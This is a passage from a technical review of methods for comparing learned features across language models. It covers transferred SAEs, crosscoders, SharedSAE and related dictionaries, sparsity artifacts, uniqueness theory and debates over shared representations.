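Suppose model A has one direction for green, while model B has three perpendicular directions for green foliage, green paint and green lights, which occur equally often. If A's activations don't distinguish the three, the best linear prediction is the average of B's directions, which has a cosine of 0.58 with each. The map then returns a direction that corresponds to none of B's features, so the one-to-many match is hidden. Comparing the transferred directions with those of an SAE trained on B would help reveal such cases.

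Transferred SAEs reconstruct poorly without further training. Between the two Gemma models, they left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that the transferred directions can't span more dimensions than the source model has, so an SAE from Pythia-70m covers at most 512 of Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions.

The transferred weights are more useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-160m from these weights, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation used to fit the map, but only applies if an SAE for the smaller model already exists. For narrow SAEs, fitting the map takes more computation than it saves.

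Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes for eight yes-or-no properties on Pythia-70m, each using 1 to 50 latents. When applied to Pythia-160m without retraining, the probes beat random latents on most datasets. After retraining, they nearly matched probes built on Pythia-160m's own SAE.

Steering vectors transferred unevenly between models. The researchers built vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language by subtracting the model's mean activation on English text from its mean activation on text in the target language. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one built for the receiving model, and for others it hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well overall than the language vectors.

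Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of latents transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called latents that fired on every version structural and the rest semantic. They correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction between the two models. Between the GPT-2 models, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. The classification is noisy, but an average transfer score could hide this difference.

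A latent that keeps its role after transfer can also gain a new one. One latent in GPT-2 small increases a later component's attention to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it increased one component's attention to the first token but decreased another's, which the researchers couldn't explain.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 in an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication. Part of their motivation was that several layers of a model may represent a feature jointly, so it makes sense to learn one dictionary for all of them. The same design works for two models:

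1. Run both models on the same text and collect their activations, x and y.
2. Feed both into one encoder, which gives each latent j a single activation f_j.
3. Reconstruct each model's activation with its own decoder directions, u_j for the first model and v_j for the second:
   - x̂ = Σ f_j u_j + b
   - ŷ = Σ f_j v_j + c
4. Train everything to reduce both reconstruction errors while keeping few latents active.

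Nobody has to match anything afterwards, because u_j and v_j belong to the same latent. The lengths of the two directions also provide a simple measure of whether a latent belongs to one model or both. For a base model and its chat version, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖))

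where u_j is the direction in the base model and v_j the one in the chat model. If both have the same length, Δ is 0.5. If the base direction has length zero, Δ is 1. Minder and colleagues label latents above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

A crosscoder cannot directly represent a one-to-many match. In the green example, it could learn three shared latents, for foliage, paint and lights, with the same direction in A but different directions in B, which would look like three one-to-one matches. Or it could learn one latent for A alone and three for B alone, which would look like four features with no counterpart. Researchers looking for one-to-many matches should therefore check for shared latents whose directions nearly coincide in one model but not in the other.

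### Universal SAEs and SPARC

An ordinary crosscoder needs activations from all its models even when someone wants to study only one. Universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues developed for vision models in 2025, give every model its own encoder and decoder but use a shared set of latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the latent activations, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from those latents. Each encoder therefore learns to produce the latent activations without input from the other models.

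SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), also has separate encoders and decoders, but it scales all activations to the same length, adds up the latent scores from all the models and keeps the k highest totals. It also trains each model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' activations.

### SharedSAE

SharedSAE, the method from Ognev and colleagues whose token alignment an earlier section described, combines ideas from both. It uses 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time, for four language models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. For each aligned piece of text, one training step works as follows:

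1. Each model m has an encoder that turns its activation x_m into a list of non-negative latent scores, a_m.
2. With probability 0.5, select the latents with the k largest entries of Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖, the sum of all models' scores after scaling each list to length 1.
3. Otherwise, pick one model at random and select the k latents with its highest scores.
4. Set all other latents to zero for every model, but leave the selected scores at their original size.
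5. Reconstruct each model from its own scores and from every other model's scores.

The scaling in step 2 prevents one model from dominating. Suppose three latents have scores of (300, 400, 0) in one model and (0.8, 0, 0.6) in another, and k is 1. The raw sum selects the second latent, which is inactive in the second model. After scaling, the scores are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the sum selects the first latent, which is active in both. In a test without scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total score.

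The loss is

average of ‖x_m − x̂_m‖² / ‖x_m‖² over models + average of ‖x_n − x̂_m→n‖² / ‖x_n‖² over ordered pairs

plus a small term that brings unused latents back into play. The vector x̂_m→n is the reconstruction of model n from model m's scores, after rescaling them to model n's typical size on that token. The second average is the cross-reconstruction loss, which pushes a latent to carry the same information in each model.

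Step 3 is a form of model dropout. It prepares the dictionary for use with a single model, when no other model's scores are available. In a smaller test, with latents selected from Gemma's scores alone, Gemma's explained variance was 0.155 without this step and 0.727 with it.

The table compares the methods by explained variance, averaged over the four models. A dedicated SAE is one trained on a single model.

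| Method | Reconstruction of a model from its own activations alone | Reconstruction of one model from another |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

SharedSAE explains 0.803 of the variance, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 that dedicated SAEs explain. The comparison with earlier methods is less certain, because Ognev and colleagues ran all of them and had to reimplement the universal SAE and the crosscoder.

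The mean cross-reconstruction of 0.749 somewhat overstates how well one model can be reconstructed from another, because all four models, including the one being reconstructed, help select the latents, and the rescaling uses that model's own scores. In a stricter test, the source model selected the latents alone and each pair of models had a fixed scale. The researchers put the reconstruction into the target model and measured how much of its predictive ability remained, where 0 means no better than a constant average activation and 1 means no loss. The mean was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the target's own latents supplied the reconstruction. However, the target's output probabilities moved about twice as far from the original as they did with its own latents. The shared latents seem to carry most, but not all, of what a model needs for prediction.

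### Aligning the models before training a dictionary

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, separate the two steps that SharedSAE combines. They first build a shared activation space and only then train an SAE on it. Each model has a linear map into the space and another out of it, called adapters, with two small networks in between that all models share. Training asks the adapters to do three things:

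- recover each model's own activation after a round trip
- recover every other model's activation on the same text
- place activations for the same text close together and those for different texts further apart

Kim and colleagues trained the space on versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, then trained one SAE on it without labels showing which model each activation came from. Each model had 32 active latents. For two models given the same text, they divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The average was between 0.591 and 0.614 for every pair. A value of 0.6 means that about 24 of the 32 active latents are the same.

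OLMo-2 was then added by training only its adapters, with everything else frozen. Its overlap with the original four models was 0.602 to 0.613, even though the SAE had never been trained on OLMo-2's activations. This is good evidence that the latents aren't specific to the original models.

The choice of models limits this conclusion. Kim and colleagues screened candidates by fitting a linear map from each one to Llama and testing how often a mapped activation could be matched to the right text among 4,096 options. The match was correct at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models that were already known to align well, after training that explicitly brought them closer together. The rejected models could be just as informative about universality.

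### When a common selection creates a match

With a joint selection, models' latents fire together by construction. Suppose the selection switches on a latent in two models on the same 1% of tokens. Its strength has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each model, but the strengths are unrelated. The Pearson correlation over all tokens is still about 0.80, because for a rare latent it is roughly

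mean² / (mean² + variance) = 1 / 1.25

The direct remedy is to let each model select its latents alone. Ognev and colleagues computed the median correlation of a latent's activations between models under both conditions:

| Method | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |

In SPARC, Gemma used only 7,719 of its latents, while OLMo-2 used 31,097. The median was 0.74 to 0.77 for pairs that include Gemma, because it covers only the small core of frequent latents that Gemma uses. The median was zero for the other pairs because it also covers thousands of rarely active latents. A median over latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many latents each model uses.

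SharedSAE's 0.785 is about 1.8 times the 0.428 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching the latents of separate SAEs after training. It is also slightly higher than the 0.770 they found between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds. Two models can't be more alike than a model is to itself, so the 0.785 doesn't measure how similar the models are. Separate SAEs divide up the activations differently, whereas the shared dictionary imposes one division on all the models and is trained to make them agree on it.

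Correlated activations also don't guarantee that latents are interchangeable. In a smaller test, removing the cross-reconstruction loss lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, so latents still tended to fire on the same text. But the explained variance when reconstructing one model from another fell from 0.602 to 0.042.

### When a sparsity penalty hides a match

Joint training can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found two causes in crosscoders that use the original sparsity penalty,

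λ Σ f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

They call the first complete shrinkage, in which the penalty shrinks a weak direction all the way to zero. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. If the latent fires at strength 1 and its base direction has length s, the base model's part of the loss is

(0.2 − s)² + λs

The minimum is at s = 0.2 − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the base direction shrinks to zero, while the chat direction still has length 0.8. Δ is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model also has the feature.

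The second cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents for each model. If one shared latent has directions of length 1 in both models, it adds 2λ to the loss when it fires at strength 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together also add 2λ, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. The same holds for the two solutions in the green example. A one-to-many match can therefore appear as a set of exclusive latents.

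Limiting the number of active latents, as BatchTopK does, helps with both problems. It doesn't shrink directions, and two separate latents count as two toward the limit instead of one.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent and calculate the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

β = Σ f_j (v_j · x) / (‖v_j‖² Σ f_j²)

The sums run over inputs. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two causes apart, they repeat the calculation separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. The feature is in the missed part under complete shrinkage, and in the reconstructed part under latent decoupling,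 because other latents have already reconstructed it.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original type of crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most chat-only latents passed.

A causal test gave a similar result. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, added their contributions to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. At the start of a response, the half of these latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half, and the three clusters in its Δ values were largely a product of the loss.

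Even BatchTopK crosscoders failed to reconstruct a part of the chat model's activations that, over full responses, mattered at least as much for its behaviour as the part they captured. They also can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires on different inputs. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, and proposes a loss that favours directions that change between the two models.

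### Features that only one model has

Exclusive features matter because they may point to behaviour that tests of an older model didn't cover. Anthropic compares the problem to editing a French edition of an encyclopedia, where the new articles are most likely to contain errors and bias.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, which they describe as preliminary work, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a shared latent reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it for only one. Training therefore assigns few latents to exclusive features, and each has to cover several of them.

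Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for model A and some for model B, and shares the rest. They present it as the first use of crosscoders to compare models with different architectures, since earlier work had compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Without specifying what to look for, they found latents for:

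- alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B
- American exceptionalism in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct
- refusal to reproduce copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B

These are plausible differences between the models, and a fixed list of tests could easily have missed them. But the number of exclusive latents is a poor measure of how much two models differ, because the researchers set it before training. If there are fewer real differences than exclusive latents, training can fill the spare latents with features that both models have.

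Minder and colleagues' test doesn't directly apply here either, because it multiplies a direction from one model by an activation from the other, which is meaningless if the models have different coordinates. One alternative is to train a probe on the second model's activations to predict when the exclusive latent fires. If the probe works well, the second model's activations at least contain the information, perhaps spread over several latents.

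SharedSAE has the opposite bias. A latent that helps only one model takes a place from all four under the joint selection, so training discourages exclusive latents. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 latents that seemed specific to one model and had little or no measurable correlation with the others. They skipped the selection step and looked at the raw encoder scores on the 50 positions where each latent was strongest. In 41 cases, another model responded too. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were clearly exclusive, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma. The models could have many more unshared features in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

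### Whether a shared latent means the same thing

A latent has the same index in every model but may not have the same meaning, so a description written for one model may not work in the others.

Ognev and colleagues wrote one description for each of 100 sampled latents and tested how clearly it identified the latent's inputs in each model. About 17% of the descriptions reached a clarity score of 0.9 in at least one model. These descriptions transferred well, averaging 0.85 across all four models. Most latents had no description good enough to transfer, but this was also true of the dedicated SAEs, where only 4% to 10% of descriptions passed.

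In another test, they described each of 90 latents four times, each time using the strongest examples from a different model. The four descriptions agreed for 88 of the latents. But they had picked latents that many models used and whose activations correlated well, so descriptions of the other latents would probably agree less often.

A latent's effects agree across models much less than its descriptions do. The researchers added a latent's direction to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For a typical latent, the overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This measure can understate agreement because it counts a word and its translation as different tokens. For example, one latent for layers of rock promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

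Steering with 12 of the latents shifted the text towards the intended topic in every model. At a moderate strength, it raised the share of responses that expressed the topic by 16 to 22 percentage points, while steering with random latents changed that share by at most 4 points. Latents for broad topics worked best, and those that detect particular tokens, such as names of months, did not work in any model. A label that correctly describes when a latent fires across models can therefore be a poor guide to how steering with that latent affects the text.

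Kim and colleagues found the same gap between information and its use when they passed an activation from Llama's lower layers through their adapters to Qwen's upper layers. In response to a question in the text about which model was writing, the combined model's output named Qwen. Across the pairs they tested, the combined model's next token matched the next token of the model supplying the upper layers 72% to 88% of the time, much more often than the two original models matched each other.

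### Checks for a jointly trained dictionary

Someone who wants to use a shared dictionary as evidence about the models can run these checks:

1. Let each model select its latents alone, and count how many latents each one uses.
2. Compare each model's reconstruction with that of a dedicated SAE. A large gap for one model suggests that the dictionary leaves out many of its features.
3. Shuffle latents that fire about equally often to see how much agreement arises by chance. With SharedSAE, the four models had 59 of their 128 active latents in common on an average token, compared with about 3 after shuffling.
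4. Test on text from another source. On Wikipedia, which the dictionary hadn't seen, SharedSAE's median correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.72.
5. Train a second shared dictionary from another seed and match its latents with the first. Ognev and colleagues found that explained variance differed by at most 0.003 across three seeds, but equally good dictionaries can still contain different latents.
6. Before calling a latent exclusive, look for its information in the other model's activations, including in groups of latents.
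7. Before reusing a label, test it in the new model. If the label will guide steering, test the latent's effect on the output as well.

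## What partial matches imply for a shared feature basis

Suppose a careful comparison of two models finds close counterparts for 40% of latents, matching groups for another 20% and nothing for the rest. This result would fit at least three views of how the models are related:

- The models use the same individual features, and imperfect dictionaries blur them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most developed case for this.
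- The models share subspaces, but the directions inside them are partly arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues argue something close to this for curved concepts.
- No set of units is privileged, so researchers should pick the description that suits their task. Leask and colleagues give this as practical advice, although they are unsure whether privileged units exist.

Much of the dispute depends on a mathematical question: do a model's activations determine a single dictionary?

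### When a dictionary is unique

Whether an activation vector has only one sparse description in a fixed dictionary depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a description with k active latents is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. If the same vector had two such descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible with a spark that large.

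For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, so descriptions with one active latent are unique, but those with two are not. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so researchers rely on simpler conditions, such as a low cosine between every pair of directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique descriptions.

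The dictionary itself is unique only if the features also occur in varied combinations. Suppose a vision model has directions for red, square and round. Inputs that are red and square fill part of a plane as the two strengths vary, and inputs that are red and round fill part of another. The planes meet in a line, the direction for red. But if everything red were also square, there would be no second plane, and many other pairs of directions would describe the red squares equally well.

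Peng and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that a model's activations are exact sums of feature directions, and that:

- at most K features are active on any input
- any 2K directions are far enough from being linearly dependent
- every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely

Under these assumptions, the dictionary is the only one with its size and K, apart from reorderings of its directions. Rescaling can't produce another because every direction has length 1. No dictionary that satisfies the same condition on its directions can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2K active latents.

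The third assumption matters for Leask and colleagues' blue-square example, in which nine combined latents replace six separate ones. A single "blue square" latent is exact only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If the two directions are at right angles and an input has blue at strength 1 and square at strength 0.5, the combined latent leaves an error of 0.35. So if the strengths vary freely, only the separate latents can describe every input exactly using two latents at a time.

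However, the theorem covers only exact reconstruction, which no real SAE achieves. An SAE with a tight limit on active latents may leave an error of this size uncorrected and activate a different latent instead.

### Features that occur together

Real features often depend on each other. For example, every labrador is also a dog. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out which latents an optimal dictionary can contain when it is trained with a penalty on total activation. The analysis requires no assumptions about how the model produces its activations.

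Take two latents that are each silent on some inputs. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions, z₂ the second latent's activation and m₂ its mean. The pair can only be stable if −cos θ lies between the lowest and highest values that

(z₂ − m₂) / m₂

takes on inputs where the first latent is silent. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

If the second latent fires independently of the first, at strength 1 on 10% of inputs, then m₂ is 0.1 and the expression ranges from −1 to 9. Every possible value of −cos θ lies in this range, so the pair passes at any angle. If instead the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, so the expression is always −1. The pair then passes only if cos θ is 1, which means the two directions are identical.

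An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore can't contain separate latents for a general feature and a special case of it. Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did violate the condition on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia, so it isn't trivially true. If an SAE has no "dog" latent that fires on labradors, the cause may be the training objective rather than how the model represents dogs. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they rule out some dictionaries but don't show that only one remains.

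Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about hierarchies. They prove that a sufficiently wide SAE with the right number of active latents has both kinds of latent, firing on the right inputs, at least for the most common families of features. The two results are consistent because the objectives differ. A penalty on total activation always favors absorption, but a fixed limit on the number of active latents doesn't if the limit is high enough.

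Even then, only the inputs on which each latent fires are settled. If a child feature c is active only when its parent p is, then for any positive λ

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

where z is a feature's activation and a its direction. Both sides add up to the same vector, and each latent fires on the same inputs in both versions. But if the original directions are at right angles and λ is 1, the child's two possible directions have a cosine of only 0.71. If λ is 2, the cosine is 0.45. Two SAEs could therefore have a perfect match for "labrador" by activation and none by decoder direction, without either being wrong.

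Multidimensional features cause a related problem. When a feature forms a ring in a plane, its two axes are almost never active separately, so there is no second plane to single out either one. The data therefore determine the plane but not which directions in it are the axes.

### The case for shared individual features

A theory of shared features has to explain why SAEs disagree. Peng and colleagues' answer is that an SAE too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones. They prove that an SAE with m latents recovers a feature if

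p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The theorem assumes that the SAE is close to optimal, has the right number of active latents and sees no pair of features that always occur together. On this account, two dictionaries agree on common features and differ mainly on rare ones.

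One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 latents, with the number of active latents increasing from 32 to 128 as the SAEs got wider. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the median for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, was 1%.

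They also found features that split and then came back. The table shows how often the latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings, in SAEs of three widths.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that a tight sparsity limit caused the splitting.

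The same explanation might apply to Leask and colleagues' evidence that wide SAEs learn composite latents. Their GPT-2 SAEs averaged 42 to 44 active latents at every width from 3,072 to 98,304. If that was too few, Peng and colleagues' theory would predict composite latents. But nobody has shown that it was too few, and Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream for future work.

The 70% figure is also less impressive than it looks. It corresponds to about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, all from a small SAE that should mostly contain common features.

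The theorem also guarantees little. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its width. For 131,072 latents, that number is about 360 times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered far more features in simulations, but the guarantee itself is compatible with almost any amount of mismatch.

These tests all compare SAEs within one model. Peng and colleagues also matched the largest SAEs of the two models by activation. About 11,000 latents (8% of each dictionary) had a counterpart with a Pearson correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or above. The matches include very specific topics, such as trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch. They show that many individual features recur in both models, but whether the models share a complete set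 is still a hypothesis.

A better test is whether the number of matched latents keeps growing as SAEs get wider. The matched share can still fall, because each wider SAE adds rarer features. The seed comparisons for Gemma-2-2B fit this pattern. As width increased from 16,384 to 65,536, the stable share fell, but the number of stable latents rose from about 11,000 to 33,000. Making the same comparison between different models would test the theory much more directly.

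### The case for shared subspaces

If individual latents are unreliable but the regions they cover recur, the region may be the better unit to compare. Two dictionaries that divide a curved concept differently may then both be valid. Bhalla and colleagues add that curvature could explain why steering with single latents often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

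*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a precise example of shared structure without shared directions. A transducer is a system with hidden states that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, given a sequence of actions. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors and each step multiplies them by a matrix. Many linear transducers can produce the same behaviour, but the smallest ones that do are all identical up to an invertible change of coordinates. These smallest transducers therefore share a state space, but their behaviour doesn't determine a particular set of axes for it.

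Cifuentes shows that this result still holds when the systems behave slightly differently, at least for systems whose smallest version has finitely many dimensions. This matters because separately trained models never behave identically. It is unknown whether language models contain linear transducers.

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes don't rule out individual features. If several ordinary features tend to be active together in a graded way, their sum can trace out a curve. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced such shapes for dates and colour codes. A ring in activation space could be either a single two-dimensional feature or a pattern in how simpler features occur together.

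The subspace view also becomes trivial if the subspaces are large. At the extreme, every SAE of a model shares the whole activation space. The region that GPT-2's unstable latents share is already too large to support claims about small groups. The view is useful only if small groups of latents span the same subspace more often than random groups of the same size.

### The case for choosing a description by task

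Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their small SAEs weren't complete, and many latents in their large ones weren't atomic. They recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

This advice is sensible whatever the truth about features. Removing a model's knowledge of Einstein may require a latent specific to Einstein, while detecting any text about scientists requires a broader one. A comparison between models could likewise use a coarse dictionary to find broad similarities and a fine one to look for differences.

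Canonical units may still exist. An SAE can fail to find them because of its sparsity limit, its penalty or its training data. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave the question open. Several descriptions can also be useful without all descriptions being equally good. If all were equally good, rotating a network's activations would make no difference.

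### Direct tests of privileged axes

An axis is privileged if the network treats it differently from other directions in the same space. Nonlinearities such as ReLU privilege the neurons' own axes. Without them, each layer could undo any rotation of the previous layer's output.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much this matters. They started with a small image classifier that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 and then:

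1. applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinear step
2. froze that layer and retrained all the later ones
3. did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network

Retraining couldn't undo the rotations. Accuracy dropped about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, and the drop was larger for later layers. The directions of individual neurons therefore matter, and random axes don't work nearly as well.

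Separately trained networks didn't learn the same axes. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-20 networks from different seeds, using the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total correlation. The correlation hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks were less correlated than two untrained ones. Many sets of axes seem to work well, and which one a network learns depends partly on chance.

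The choice of axes may happen early in the network. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new seed, the later neurons matched much better. This happened in both ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Later layers seem to inherit many of their axes from earlier ones, so a small random difference near the input could cause mismatches throughout the network.

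Kapoor and colleagues conclude that networks converge on a shared coordinate system, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They matched units between two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds, then rotated one network's activations at random and matched the units again. The match got worse in every convolutional layer, even when they kept only the best-matched units.

The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Kapoor and colleagues show that the networks' own axes match better than random ones do, while Brown and colleagues show that the match is far from complete and doesn't improve with width. For example, an average correlation of 0.4 could be well above the correlation after rotation and still leave most of each unit's behaviour unexplained.

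The drop that Kapoor and colleagues found may also have a cause other than training. Many channels in an untrained network might respond more strongly to high-contrast images, which would make them correlate with channels in any other network. A random rotation mixes channels with positive and negative signs, so it would remove much of this correlation. Brown and colleagues' result for untrained networks makes this a serious possibility. Repeating the rotation test on untrained networks would show whether training is responsible.

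Both studies concern neurons in image classifiers. SAE latents don't have to line up with neurons, so the lack of shared neuron axes doesn't mean that the underlying features differ.

### What a mismatch can refute

If two models have the same features and both dictionaries recover them, the latents should match. A mismatch could mean that the models have different features or that the dictionaries failed to recover them. The second explanation is more likely if two SAEs of the same model disagree almost as much.

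Noise in the dictionaries doesn't explain all of the mismatch between models. If it did, SAEs from two models would match as well as two SAEs from one model. But in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, SAEs from two Pythia models with the same architecture and data but different seeds matched less well than two SAEs from one Pythia model.

The second model might have the same features at different strengths, which would lead its SAE to recover a different selection of them. This explanation needs its own evidence, such as a check of whether the unmatched latents appear when the second model's SAE is wider. If researchers blame the SAE for every mismatch without such checks, no result could count against the hypothesis that the models share features.

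### What an agreement can prove

Two dictionaries can also agree because they were trained on the same text, even if the models have learned nothing. For example, if two untrained models each assign a random vector to every token, a wide enough SAE with one active latent would learn one latent per token in each model. The two "cat" latents would fire on exactly the same inputs, with a correlation of 1, and every other latent would also have a perfect counterpart.

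Real transformers with random weights are more complicated, but they have a similar problem, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These metrics typically measure how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. An SAE can therefore get good scores on a model that has learned nothing, so matching descriptions for two models are weak evidence that training produced the same feature in both.

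Some agreement is still useful evidence. Far fewer latents were stable across seeds when GPT-2 had random weights than when it was trained, so the rate at which latents reappear with a similar direction is a better test of learned structure than the clarity of their descriptions. A match rate between two models is evidence of shared learned structure only to the extent that it exceeds the rate between untrained versions of the same models.

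Shared training data are harder to control for. If two models are trained on the same web pages, both may develop a feature for cookie notices because those pages contain many of them. The match would be real, but it wouldn't show that models in general develop this feature.

Peng and colleagues' comparison of SAEs trained on different texts addresses only part of this problem, because both SAEs use activations from the same model. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since they must be at right angles to each other and can change a lot when the data change slightly. A harder baseline would be a sparse dictionary trained on plain word counts. Any topic that such a dictionary also recovers could come from the text alone.

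### Similar geometry without matching features

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a broader claim about similarity between models. It holds that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Cifuentes summarises three proposed causes:

- Training favours simple solutions.
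- Larger models can express more solutions, so it is more likely that their solutions overlap.
- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models on pictures that have captions:

1. Run the pictures through the vision model and the captions through the language model.
2. For each picture, find the k pictures closest to it in the vision model's space.
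3. For its caption, find the k captions closest to it in the language model's space.
4. Count how many of the same items appear in both lists, and average the result.

In a test with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better scored higher on this measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with a million pairs and found a much weaker trend.

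The size of the collection probably matters because a larger one tests finer distinctions. Among 1,024 pictures, a beagle's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, so two models can match if both group dogs together. A million pictures may include hundreds of beagles, and to match, the models have to represent details such as pose and background similarly. The original result may therefore show that better models share broad categories, but not that they share finer ones.

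*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) summarises further criticism. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that some results depend strongly on the evaluation setup, and that the link between performance and alignment doesn't extend to newer families of language models. Other critics argue that similarity scores mean little without a baseline for unrelated models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* adds comparisons with untrained models and with models trained explicitly to align pictures and text.

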